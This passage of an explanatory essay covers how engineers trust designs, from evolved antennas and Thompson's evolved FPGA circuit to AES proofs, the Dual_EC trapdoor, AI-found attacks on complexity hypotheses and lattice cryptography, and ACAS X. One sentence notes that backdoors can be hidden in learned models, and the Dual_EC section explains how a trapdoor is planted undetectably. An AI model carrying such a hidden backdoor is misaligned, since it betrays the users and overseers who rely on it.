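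While the evolved antenna was being tested for flight, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to send some signal upwards, at angles of 0 to 40 degrees from the vertical. By a small impossibility theorem, no antenna with four identical arms could do this, however the search bent them. Directly overhead, the signal from each arm is the same as its neighbour's turned through 90 degrees, and four such signals cancel.

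The team therefore switched to a single arm without branches, which was also easier to build accurately. Because the satellite would spin about 40 times a minute, they replaced one of the penalties with a penalty for signals that varied as it turned. They had a new antenna within a month, and tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that it met the revised requirements. The antenna became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

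### The Chu limit on small antennas

The best-known impossibility theorem about antennas is the Chu limit, which Lan Jen Chu derived in 1948. It concerns an antenna's Q, which compares the energy stored in the fields around the antenna with the energy it radiates or loses as heat. An antenna with a high Q works over only a narrow range of frequencies. The width of that range, as a fraction of the central frequency, is roughly 1/Q.

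Gustafsson (2024) gives the limit for an antenna that radiates equally all the way round and fits inside a sphere of radius a:

Q ≥ 1/(ka)³ + 1/(ka), where k = 2π/wavelength.

Q must be at least 8 + 2 = 10 if ka is 0.5, and at least 64 + 4 = 68 if ka is 0.25. At 100 megahertz, in the FM radio band, these ka values correspond to spheres with radii of about 24 and 12 centimetres. Halving the radius therefore reduces the bandwidth the antenna could cover from roughly 10 megahertz to about 1.5.

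Chu's argument holds for metal of any shape inside the sphere. Outside the sphere, any field an antenna radiates is a sum of standard patterns called spherical waves. Each wave stores some energy near the sphere, and Chu calculated how much by representing the wave as an electrical circuit. The simplest wave stores the least energy for the power it radiates, so its Q is the lowest possible. No antenna inside the sphere can have a lower Q, even if a computer searches every shape.

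Later theorists refined the limit. Gustafsson (2016) lists a stricter limit for very small antennas, 1.5/(ka)³, and a looser one, 1/(2(ka)³) + 1/(ka), for antennas that combine two basic types of wave. Chu's limit also rests on assumptions that a design need not satisfy. According to *Fundamentals of Antenna Bandwidth and Quality Factors* (2025), an antenna tuned with components whose properties change with frequency can have a Q below Chu's limit. However, it wastes more power, and the advantage appears only when engineers define bandwidth by a small enough drop in power.

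The Chu limit had almost no bearing on the Space Technology 5 antenna. The wavelength at the receiving frequency was about 4.2 centimetres, and a sphere around the permitted cylinder had a radius of about 10.8 centimetres. That makes ka about 16 and the lower limit on Q about 0.06. The two operating frequencies were 16% apart, so an antenna with a single resonance covering both would have needed a Q of about 6 or less, which is about a hundred times the limit. The simple cancellation argument about four arms affected the design far more.

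### Lower limits for optical devices

The Chu limit is one formula for all small antennas, but for optical devices, researchers can compute a separate limit for each design problem. In inverse design, a computer divides a device into thousands of small patches and chooses a material for each, such as silicon or air, so that light passing through forms a desired pattern. The search improves the device through small changes until no small change helps. This does not show whether a completely different arrangement would work much better.

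In *Computational Bounds For Photonic Design*, Angeris, Vučković and Boyd (2018) showed how to use Lagrange duality to compute a score that no arrangement can beat. Control engineers use the same tool to rule out every linear controller at once. A made-up device with a single patch illustrates the method.

Suppose the designer can set the patch to any strength t between 1 and 2. Light of two colours passes through it, producing fields x and y that satisfy tx = 1 and ty = 1, so both fields equal 1/t. The designer wants x to be 1 and y to be ½, which is impossible because the two fields are always equal. The score is half the sum of the squared errors. The best choice is t = 4/3, which makes both fields ¾ and gives the lowest possible score, 1/16, or 0.0625.

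Someone who did not know the best compromise could still find a lower limit on the score. The trick is to let the fields violate the physical equations and to charge for the violations:

total = ½(x − 1)² + ½(y − ½)² + (1/6)(tx − 1) − (1/6)(ty − 1).

A real device obeys the equations, so its charges are zero and its total equals its score. The smallest total over all values of x, y and t, including impossible ones, therefore cannot exceed the lowest score of any real device. For a given t, the smallest total over x and y is t/12 − t²/36. For t between 1 and 2, this is smallest at the two ends, where it equals 1/18, or about 0.056. No device can score lower than that, so no redesign could improve the compromise by more than 11%.

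The multipliers 1/6 and −1/6 give the tightest limit for this problem, but any multipliers give a valid one. The list of multipliers is therefore a certificate that anyone can check by putting it into the formula.

The method works for devices with thousands of patches because each patch appears in only one place in the equations. Once the computer has solved for the fields, it can handle each patch separately by comparing only its two extreme settings. Finding the Lagrange multipliers that give the tightest bound is a convex problem, although finding the best device is not. Angeris and colleagues solved a case with 63,001 grid points in about eight minutes on an ordinary two-core computer.

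One test of the method used a two-dimensional resonator, a device that traps waves in chosen regions, with a different target region for each of three frequencies. Local search found designs that scored close to the computed limit. This showed that the designs were nearly optimal, which the search alone could not have shown.

The limit is not always so close. If the single patch in the made-up device can only be one of two materials, with t equal to 1 or 2, the best score rises to 0.125. The computed limit stays at 0.056, so a designer who had already found the best device might spend a long time searching for a better one. The same three researchers noted in *Heuristic Methods and Performance Bounds for Photonic Design* (2020) that the limits can be very weak when the score depends on the field at only one point. Adding equations that every real field must satisfy can strengthen the limits.

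Researchers have also worked out limits for absorption, scattering, heat radiation and optical communication, and *Physical limits on electromagnetic response* (2021) draws on many of these results. The theory of these limits is less complete than the theory of codes. In *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics*, Miller and Monticone (2026) compare its aims to Shannon's limits on communication, but they say it still lacks a universal framework and has many open questions.

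As with filters and controllers, the score may leave out something important, such as how the device behaves when it warms up. Angeris and colleagues allow for this by scoring one structure in several scenarios, for example at different temperatures, and adding the results. Their lower limit also applies to the combined score, but the designer still has to decide which scenarios to include.

Deep learning can speed up this kind of search. In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing radio-frequency chips. A neural network predicts how a pattern of metal will respond to signals, so the search doesn't have to solve Maxwell's equations for every candidate, and a design takes minutes. The resulting patterns look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said. He added that the method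 has pitfalls that human designers still have to correct. But nobody has to trust the network's predictions about a finished pattern, because a conventional simulation can check them.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Thompson's experiment had no simulator to check against. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that distinguishes a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Its output was supposed to be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

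Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with many small cells that can be rewired by loading a new configuration. Each cell normally performs a simple logical operation, such as AND. He used a corner of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. A conventional designer would time the input with a clock or with components outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary, and many people thought the task impossible.

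The search began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and measured the average output voltage for each tone. A larger difference between the averages gave the configuration a higher score. Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The best circuit in generation 220 did little more than copy its input to its output. By generation 2,550 the best output was a jumble of waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". After about 4,100 generations the output was clean. The logic cells are made of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and the search had used that behaviour directly, so the cells were not performing logic in the usual sense.

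To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without changing the circuit's behaviour. He could fix all but 32 of the 100 cells. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. One had two active signals passing through it, but its own output was not connected to anything, and fixing that output severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

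The circuit worked perfectly within the temperature range of the search, which spanned about 10 degrees Celsius. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb, the output for the higher tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 degrees, the output for the lower tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit's only measure of time was the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature.

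Thompson's circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon. When he loaded the configuration onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

Thompson and Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit and found that it settles into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and stays there until the input goes low again. This pause lasts about 500 microseconds for one tone and 50 for the other. Within 200 nanoseconds after the pause ends, the output correctly reflects how long it lasted. It is unclear how the circuit measures this time, because nothing in it appears to change during the pause.

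Thompson and Layzell monitored internal signals and power consumption, and built a detector for very short pulses, but found no hidden activity. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a version built from separate chips distinguished the tones. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance in the chip slowly gains or loses charge during the pause. They did explain the unconnected cells, which lie on or beside the paths of timing-critical signals and slightly alter those signals' delays.

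The analysis of Thompson's circuit never identified the timing mechanism, but even this partial understanding gave a reason to expect the circuit to keep working, which half-second tests could not. A circuit with feedback loops can behave well for a long time and then suddenly change. Thompson's circuit, however, returns to the same fixed state every time its input goes high, so earlier events have little chance to build up into a failure.

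### The oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* describes a search on real hardware that also had a flawed score. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. He gave the search ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but no capacitors, which normally set the timing.

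A random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so a score that rewarded only oscillation could not guide the search at first. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output signals, even if they were just noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some of the other circuits also scored well, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, he found that they were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory instead of oscillating stably. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to look like the output of an oscillator. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near the circuit.

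Even the successful circuits depended on their particular transistors and surroundings. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In an earlier experiment, circuits worked only while the oscilloscope Layzell used to observe them was connected, because current flowed to ground through it.

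Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found similar problems on newer chips. They loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model, and its frequency ranged from 9.4 to 9.9 million cycles per second. They also evolved an oscillator, scoring each circuit on the number of pulses it produced in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and later counts missed the target by up to 100 cycles per second.

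Little research of this kind took place between Thompson's work and that of Whitley and colleagues, who attribute the gap mainly to the manufacturer discontinuing the chip Thompson had used. The configuration formats of later chips were secret, so researchers could not alter the wiring directly until others reverse-engineered one. Other writers attribute the gap to the difficulty of scaling up the experiments and how long each circuit took to test.

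### Why the antenna was easier to trust

Engineers could rely on the antenna but not on the circuit, and a known limit does not explain the difference. The antenna's requirements were far from the Chu limit, and the computed limits for optical devices show only how much better another design could be.

The difference lies in what each test could show about other conditions, not in the number of tests. Thompson's search ran about 250,000 tests on real hardware, while the antenna's designers built and measured only a few finished antennas. According to Maxwell's equations, an antenna's behaviour depends on its shape, its materials and the objects around it. An engineer who has measured one antenna can therefore expect an accurate copy to behave the same way, and knows that the satellite's body matters but a soldering iron in the next room does not. Thompson had no comparable theory of his circuit,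 so he could discover only by trial that it depended on temperature or on the choice of chip.

The simulator also restricted what the search could use. An evolved antenna could not come to depend on a nearby computer, because the simulation did not contain one. This restriction is an advantage for an engineer who wants a device to work elsewhere. Bird and Layzell also note the restriction but regard it as a drawback, because they wanted to know how animals acquire new senses. They argue that a simulation cannot show this, since the experimenter has to decide in advance which influences exist.

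Simulators have errors, and a search can find designs that score well only because of them. The antenna simulation assumed an infinite metal sheet under the antenna, which could have caused such errors. Measurements of the finished antenna could reveal a design that relied on them, because the search had not used those measurements to choose it. Thompson's tests provided much weaker evidence of this kind, since he had selected the circuit with the same equipment, on the same chip, in the same room. The radio went unnoticed until Layzell examined its output with an instrument that had not been used for scoring.

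One remedy is to test circuits under more varied conditions. Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and he later built equipment to control such conditions. This should produce more robust circuits, but he acknowledged that no experiment could include every combination. Varied testing also helps only with influences that someone has thought to vary, and few people would have thought of the soldering iron.

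The other remedy is to restrict the design until a simple model describes it accurately. Designers of ordinary digital chips do this by letting signals travel around feedback loops only at fixed moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every transistor has time to settle fully on or off. An engineer can then treat the chip as pure logic and ignore small differences in temperature or manufacture. Thompson deliberately removed these restrictions. He believed that his circuit therefore took up significantly less silicon than a human designer would have needed for the same task.

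## Ciphers that rest on assumed hardness

A cipher scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Unlike an antenna, whose surroundings do not change in response to its design, a cipher has opponents who study its design and look for inputs that defeat it. Cryptographers assume that these opponents know everything about the cipher except the key. Years of trouble-free use are weak evidence that a cipher is secure, because it may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has tried.

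Shannon, whose theorem bounds error-correcting codes, also proved that a cipher can hide a message completely from an opponent with unlimited computing power only if the key is at least as long as the message. Few people can exchange keys that long, so practical ciphers use short ones, often of 128 bits. An opponent who tried all 2¹²⁸ keys would find the right one. These ciphers are therefore secure only if no method is much faster, which nobody has proved for any cipher in common use.

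### What the proof about AES covers

The most widely used cipher of this kind is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed in the 1990s. It encrypts 16 bytes at a time, arranged in a four-by-four square. With a 128-bit key, it has ten rounds. Each round consists of the following steps, except that the last round omits step 3.

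1. Replace every byte with another, using a fixed table called an S-box.
2. Shift the rows, so that the four bytes of each column move to four different columns.
3. Mix the four bytes within each column.
4. Add 16 bytes derived from the key.

Daemen and Rijmen chose these steps partly to resist differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, the opponent obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and predicts how the difference changes from round to round. Adding the key doesn't change the difference, and shifting and mixing change it predictably, so only the S-boxes introduce uncertainty. An S-box is active if the two messages give it different inputs. In AES, a given change to an S-box's input produces a given change to its output for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, a probability of at most 2⁻⁶.

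A differential trail specifies the difference at every step. Any trail through four rounds of AES has at least 25 active S-boxes, so its probability is at most (2⁻⁶)²⁵, or 2⁻¹⁵⁰.

The proof depends on a property of the mixing step. If the two versions of a column differ at all, the column is active, and they differ in at least five of eight bytes, counting the four before mixing and the four after. The differing bytes before mixing come from active S-boxes in that round, and those after mixing enter active S-boxes in the next. Each active column in the first round's mixing therefore accounts for at least five active S-boxes in rounds one and two. The same holds for the third round's mixing and rounds three and four.

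In the second round's mixing, the four bytes entering any active column come from four different columns of the first round, and the four bytes leaving it go to four different columns of the third. At least five of these eight bytes differ, so the first and third rounds have at least five active columns between them. Each of those columns accounts for at least five active S-boxes, which gives a total of at least 25.

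An opponent who encrypted every possible pair of messages with a given difference would have at most about one chance in eight million of seeing any pair follow a particular trail. But the opponent needs to predict only the first and last differences, and many trails can connect the same two. In 2007, Liam Keliher and Jiayuan Sui proved that all the trails between two given differences have a combined probability of at most about 2⁻¹¹³. Both bounds assume that the key bytes added in each round are independent and random, although AES computes them all from one short key.

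The theorem also covers only one kind of attack. The bound fully applies to a four-round version of AES, yet an opponent can break that version with 512 chosen messages. Lars Knudsen found the attack on Square, an earlier cipher that he published with Daemen and Rijmen in 1997. The opponent encrypts 256 messages that are identical except in one byte, which takes every possible value. After three rounds, the 256 values at each byte position always sum to zero in the cipher's arithmetic. The opponent guesses one byte of the last round's key, undoes the last S-box and checks whether the sum is zero. A wrong guess passes about one time in 256, so a second batch of 256 messages eliminates nearly all of them.

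Daemen and Rijmen knew about this attack and gave AES more rounds than the attack could break. The best attacks that are much faster than trying every key now reach seven of the ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced another improved attack on a shortened version, but it does not threaten AES as people use it. The remaining rounds are a safety margin based on experience with past attacks rather than on a theorem.

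### Proofs that start from an assumption

AES requires both parties to share a secret key. In a public-key system, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt. Designers of these systems often supply a security reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the system could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

Michael Rabin published an early example in 1979. The public key, N, is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after division by N. Decrypting means finding a square root in this arithmetic, which is easy for someone who knows the primes. Suppose an opponent has a machine that finds such roots without knowing the primes. With N = 77, the opponent could use it like this.

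1. Choose a random number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Ask the machine for a square root of 23. There are four: 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. The machine has no information about which root the opponent started from, so half the time it returns 32 or 45. If it returns 32, subtract 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes.

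Breaking Rabin's system is therefore at least as hard as factoring N. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Proving that any public-key system is secure would be a major achievement, because it would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

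The reduction can also be used as an attack. If an opponent can persuade the owner of the private key to decrypt numbers the opponent chooses, the owner can take the place of the machine in step 2, and the opponent learns the primes. The proof is still correct, but it covers only an opponent who sees just the public key and encrypted messages. In cryptography, the environment model includes assumptions about what an opponent can do, and real opponents sometimes do things the model leaves out.

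### Constants without an explanation

Even a correct proof or a long record of failed attacks may not reassure users who do not know where a cipher's fixed numbers came from. In 1977 the US government adopted IBM's cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Its eight S-boxes were tables of numbers, and the main criteria for choosing those numbers were secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, had advised IBM, so critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables.

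Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. The attack needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, while versions with random S-boxes were much easier to break. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained that the team had known about the attack since 1974, had chosen the S-boxes to resist it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

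So the tables had made DES stronger, but outsiders could not confirm this until other researchers rediscovered the attack. The tables gave less protection against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. That attack needs about 2⁴³ messages. The most serious weakness of DES was its short key length of 56 bits, which had always been public. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in 56 hours.

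Suspicion of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator used to make keys, was better founded. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised it in 2006. The standard specified two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. The standard included no explanation of how the points were chosen. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it adds P to itself s times and takes the first coordinate of the result as the new s. It then adds Q to itself s times and outputs most of the first coordinate of that result.

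In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, showed that this design permits a trapdoor. Someone who knows a number e for which P = eQ can recover the whole point sQ from one output by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying sQ by e gives e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP. The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number, so that person can then predict everything the generator will produce.

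Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse anyone of planting the trapdoor, and mathematics alone could not settle whether anyone had. Some e exists for every such pair of points, but experts believe that computing it from P and Q is infeasible. Someone who picked e first and computed P from Q would know it, but the published points would look the same. The generator would also behave the same, so no test of it could reveal whether anyone knew e. Researchers have since shown how to hide similar backdoors in learned models.

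In 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden implicated the NSA, and NIST withdrew the Dual_EC generator in 2014. In 2015, the equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC with the company's own point Q, and researchers established that an intruder had replaced that Q in 2012. The firewalls continued to work normally, but whoever had chosen the new Q could probably decrypt traffic passing through them.

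Many designers now publish how they derive their constants. The hash function SHA-256, which computes short fingerprints of files, uses 64 constants taken from the cube roots of the first 64 primes. The designers of AES defined its S-box by a short algebraic formula, so anyone can recompute the table and check that no entry in the differential count exceeds 4. A public derivation makes a trapdoor less likely because it leaves the designer little freedom to choose the constants. It does not show that the constants are good, and some freedom usually remains. In 2014, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated this remaining freedom by trying many plausible recipes until one produced an elliptic curve whose constant contained the string BADA55. A dishonest designer could search in the same way for a curve with a secret weakness.

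### When assumed limits turn out to be false

A security reduction is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, and in October 2026 several well-known assumptions about hardness failed. Two of them concerned problems that computers can solve, but apparently not quickly. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of n places, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. After decades of failing to lower either exponent, researchers hypothesized that it could not be done, and used reductions to conclude that many other problems were hard too.

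Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem, Zero-k-Clique. During a session without human input, Claude found the central algorithm, which solves that problem faster than the constructions assume. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result, and an Anthropic model checked the main theorems in Lean.

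The practical gain is negligible. For a billion numbers, the 3SUM algorithm would save less than 2% of the steps even with no overhead. But the hypotheses had ruled out any improvement in the exponent.

As with Rabin's system, the reductions were useful in both directions. Researchers had shown that a fast way to find which links in a sparse network belong to a triangle would also give fast algorithms for 3SUM and APSP. They took this as strong evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude's algorithm solves a lopsided version of that problem, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the others. With small changes, the reductions then converted it into faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many other problems. One new idea thus sped up many of the hundreds of linked problems that had looked like independent evidence of hardness.

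Some limits on 3SUM and APSP were proved for a restricted class of algorithms and still hold within it, like the floor for symmetric filters. For example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite a proof that APSP needs about n³ operations if a program may only add numbers and take the smaller of two. Their algorithm avoids this limit by removing the distances and multiplying matrices of whole numbers. The assumed limits, which covered every possible algorithm, were false.

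Later that month, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proposed returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. They showed that many results derived from the refuted hypothesis still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents. They also discussed which even weaker hypotheses could replace it if it is also refuted.

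These refutations concern what happens as n grows without limit. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out more generally that such a refutation does not show whether the new method is faster at any particular size. People who rely on a cipher need to know how much computation it takes to break it at the size they use, which neither the old hypothesis nor its refutation establishes.

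### The attacks on lattice cryptography

The same distinction mattered a month later, when an attack affected cryptography that governments had already standardised. Because a quantum computer could break systems based on factoring, NIST has standardised replacements, most of which rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem is to find a secret list of numbers from many published linear equations that it almost satisfies, each with a small random error. School algebra would be enough to find the secret if the equations were exact, but with the errors the best known methods are far too slow.

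The equations need a large table of coefficients. To save space, the standards ML-KEM (for exchanging keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures) use structured lattices, in which 256 numbers generate a block of 65,536 coefficients. Designers of error-correcting codes add structure so that the intended receiver can decode, but an opponent may also be able to use the structure in a cipher.

The first AI attack on a structured-lattice system was made in July 2026 against HAWK, a signature scheme being considered for standardisation. According to The Hacker News (2026), Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours. It reduced the estimated work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps for the smallest version, a factor of 67 million. For the two larger versions, the work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which are still too many to be practical. Researchers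 had been able to study and attack HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. The vendor newsletter qtonicquantum reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, though they had known of the attack for weeks.

In November, an internal Claude model produced a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems, including versions of the one behind the standards. For a fixed rank, which is the number of structured blocks side by side, the algorithm takes about n^(c log n) steps, where n is the size of each block and c is a constant. This growth is quasi-polynomial, far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had expected. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had seen only the paper's title, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

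After Anthropic released the paper, Aaronson added the qualification that the computation required also grows exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on encryption could depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks before publication, explained that the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by raising the rank, whereas the attack gains its advantage as n grows. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For comparison, trying every 128-bit AES key takes 2¹²⁸ attempts. Older attacks on the standards require much less computation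 than the new one, and even they are far beyond practical reach.

The group therefore advised organisations to continue adopting the standards, since delay would leave them with older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. NIST (2026) also said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards. But the group expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic said that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in both standards. These judgements are compatible because the standards are no easier to break with known methods than before, but cryptographers had wrongly believed that quantum computers could not exploit this kind of structure.

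Unstructured lattices looked safer after the episode. Other papers in the same release strengthened the theory behind them, and Anthropic reported that it had found no better quantum attack on them and no better conventional attack on mainstream systems of either kind. The group counted this as meaningful evidence. It urged AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack, what they had tried and how much effort they had spent. Without those details, nobody can judge how strongly a failed attack supports a system's security.

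In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks. That trust can quickly lose its basis when attackers improve, as it did with HAWK. A failed attack is evidence about the attackers' methods as well as the system, and the reviewers who passed HAWK did not have the methods that broke it.

In the joint statement, both companies also disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in other cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics. The companies have not published details, but they said these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, although the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed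 up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

Cryptographers cannot rule out that another assumption will fail, so they try to limit the damage if one does. The review group recommended combining two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both, and building systems that let engineers replace a broken scheme quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

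## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A collision avoidance system has an unusually clear specification. It must prevent every near midair collision, in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. No system can guarantee this, because two aircraft may already be too close to escape when they detect each other. Engineers have tried three kinds of design: hand-written rules, a computer-optimised table, and neural networks trained to imitate such a table.

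Large airliners carry a rule-based system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend. Its rules assume that pilots respond in a standard way. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. TCAS did not reverse its advisories, and the aircraft collided.

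### A table computed from a model

In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) described a replacement, ACAS X, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was developing with other organisations for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the positions and velocities of the two aircraft), actions (the possible advisories, including none), and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The designers also assign a very large cost to a near midair collision and a small cost to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

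A computer then finds the best action in every state by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. For example, suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an advisory. With no advisory, the aircraft stays at its height half the time and otherwise drifts one step up or down with equal probability. After a "climb" advisory, it rises one step 80% of the time and otherwise stays at its height. A "descend" advisory works the same way in the other direction.

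1. One second before passing, at the same height as the intruder, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. "Climb" costs 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210. The computer records "climb" and 210.
2. One step above the intruder, "climb" costs only 10, because neither outcome is a collision. "Descend" costs 10 one step below.
3. Two seconds before passing, at the same height, the computer uses the costs it has just recorded. Doing nothing costs 0.5 × 210 + 0.5 × 10 = 110. "Climb" costs 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 210 = 60, so it is again the better choice.

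This procedure accounts for every possible future without listing them all. The real model had up to ten million states and more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, but the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The resulting table occupied about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second and looks up the best advisory.

Each entry in the table has a clear meaning, the expected cost of one action in one situation, but nobody could read them all. The table is also a holistic design, in that raising the cost of a collision changes nearly every entry, because the computer calculates each one from entries for later moments. Engineers can plot slices of the table and explain some of what they see. One plot surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. It showed that when two aircraft are at nearly the same height,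 it can be best to wait and see which one ends up higher before issuing an advisory.

### What "optimal" means for the table

Dynamic programming proves that no other set of decisions has a lower expected cost, but only for the given model and costs. If the model assumes that pilots always take five seconds to respond, the optimal table issues no advisory in the last five seconds, because none could help. The designers of ACAS X therefore gave the model a wide range of response times. They did not model approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. In simulations of those approaches, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third.

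The costs are a matter of judgement. In the made-up encounter, the designer set the cost of an advisory at a hundredth of the cost of a collision, so an advisory in the last second is worth issuing only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than one percentage point. The ACAS X team tuned the logic over six rounds of testing. In each round they simulated many encounters, including replays of more than 100,000 real ones recorded by radar, and experts asked for changes. In the end, ACAS X had a 47% lower collision risk than TCAS in simulation and issued 40% fewer alerts. The team relied on simulation and expert opinion to choose between rounds, because every round could produce a table that was optimal for its own model and costs.

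The designers planned to standardise the table itself, so that manufacturers could install a new version without changing any code.

### Checking the table against a theorem

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues compared a later version of the airliner table with mathematical proofs. They first worked out when each advisory is safe, without using the table.

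One advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until reaching that rate. If the aircraft was level and the pilot responds immediately, then after the first few seconds it has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet by time t, in seconds. It is therefore at least 100 feet higher after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe against an intruder in level flight at the original height if the intruder needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally.

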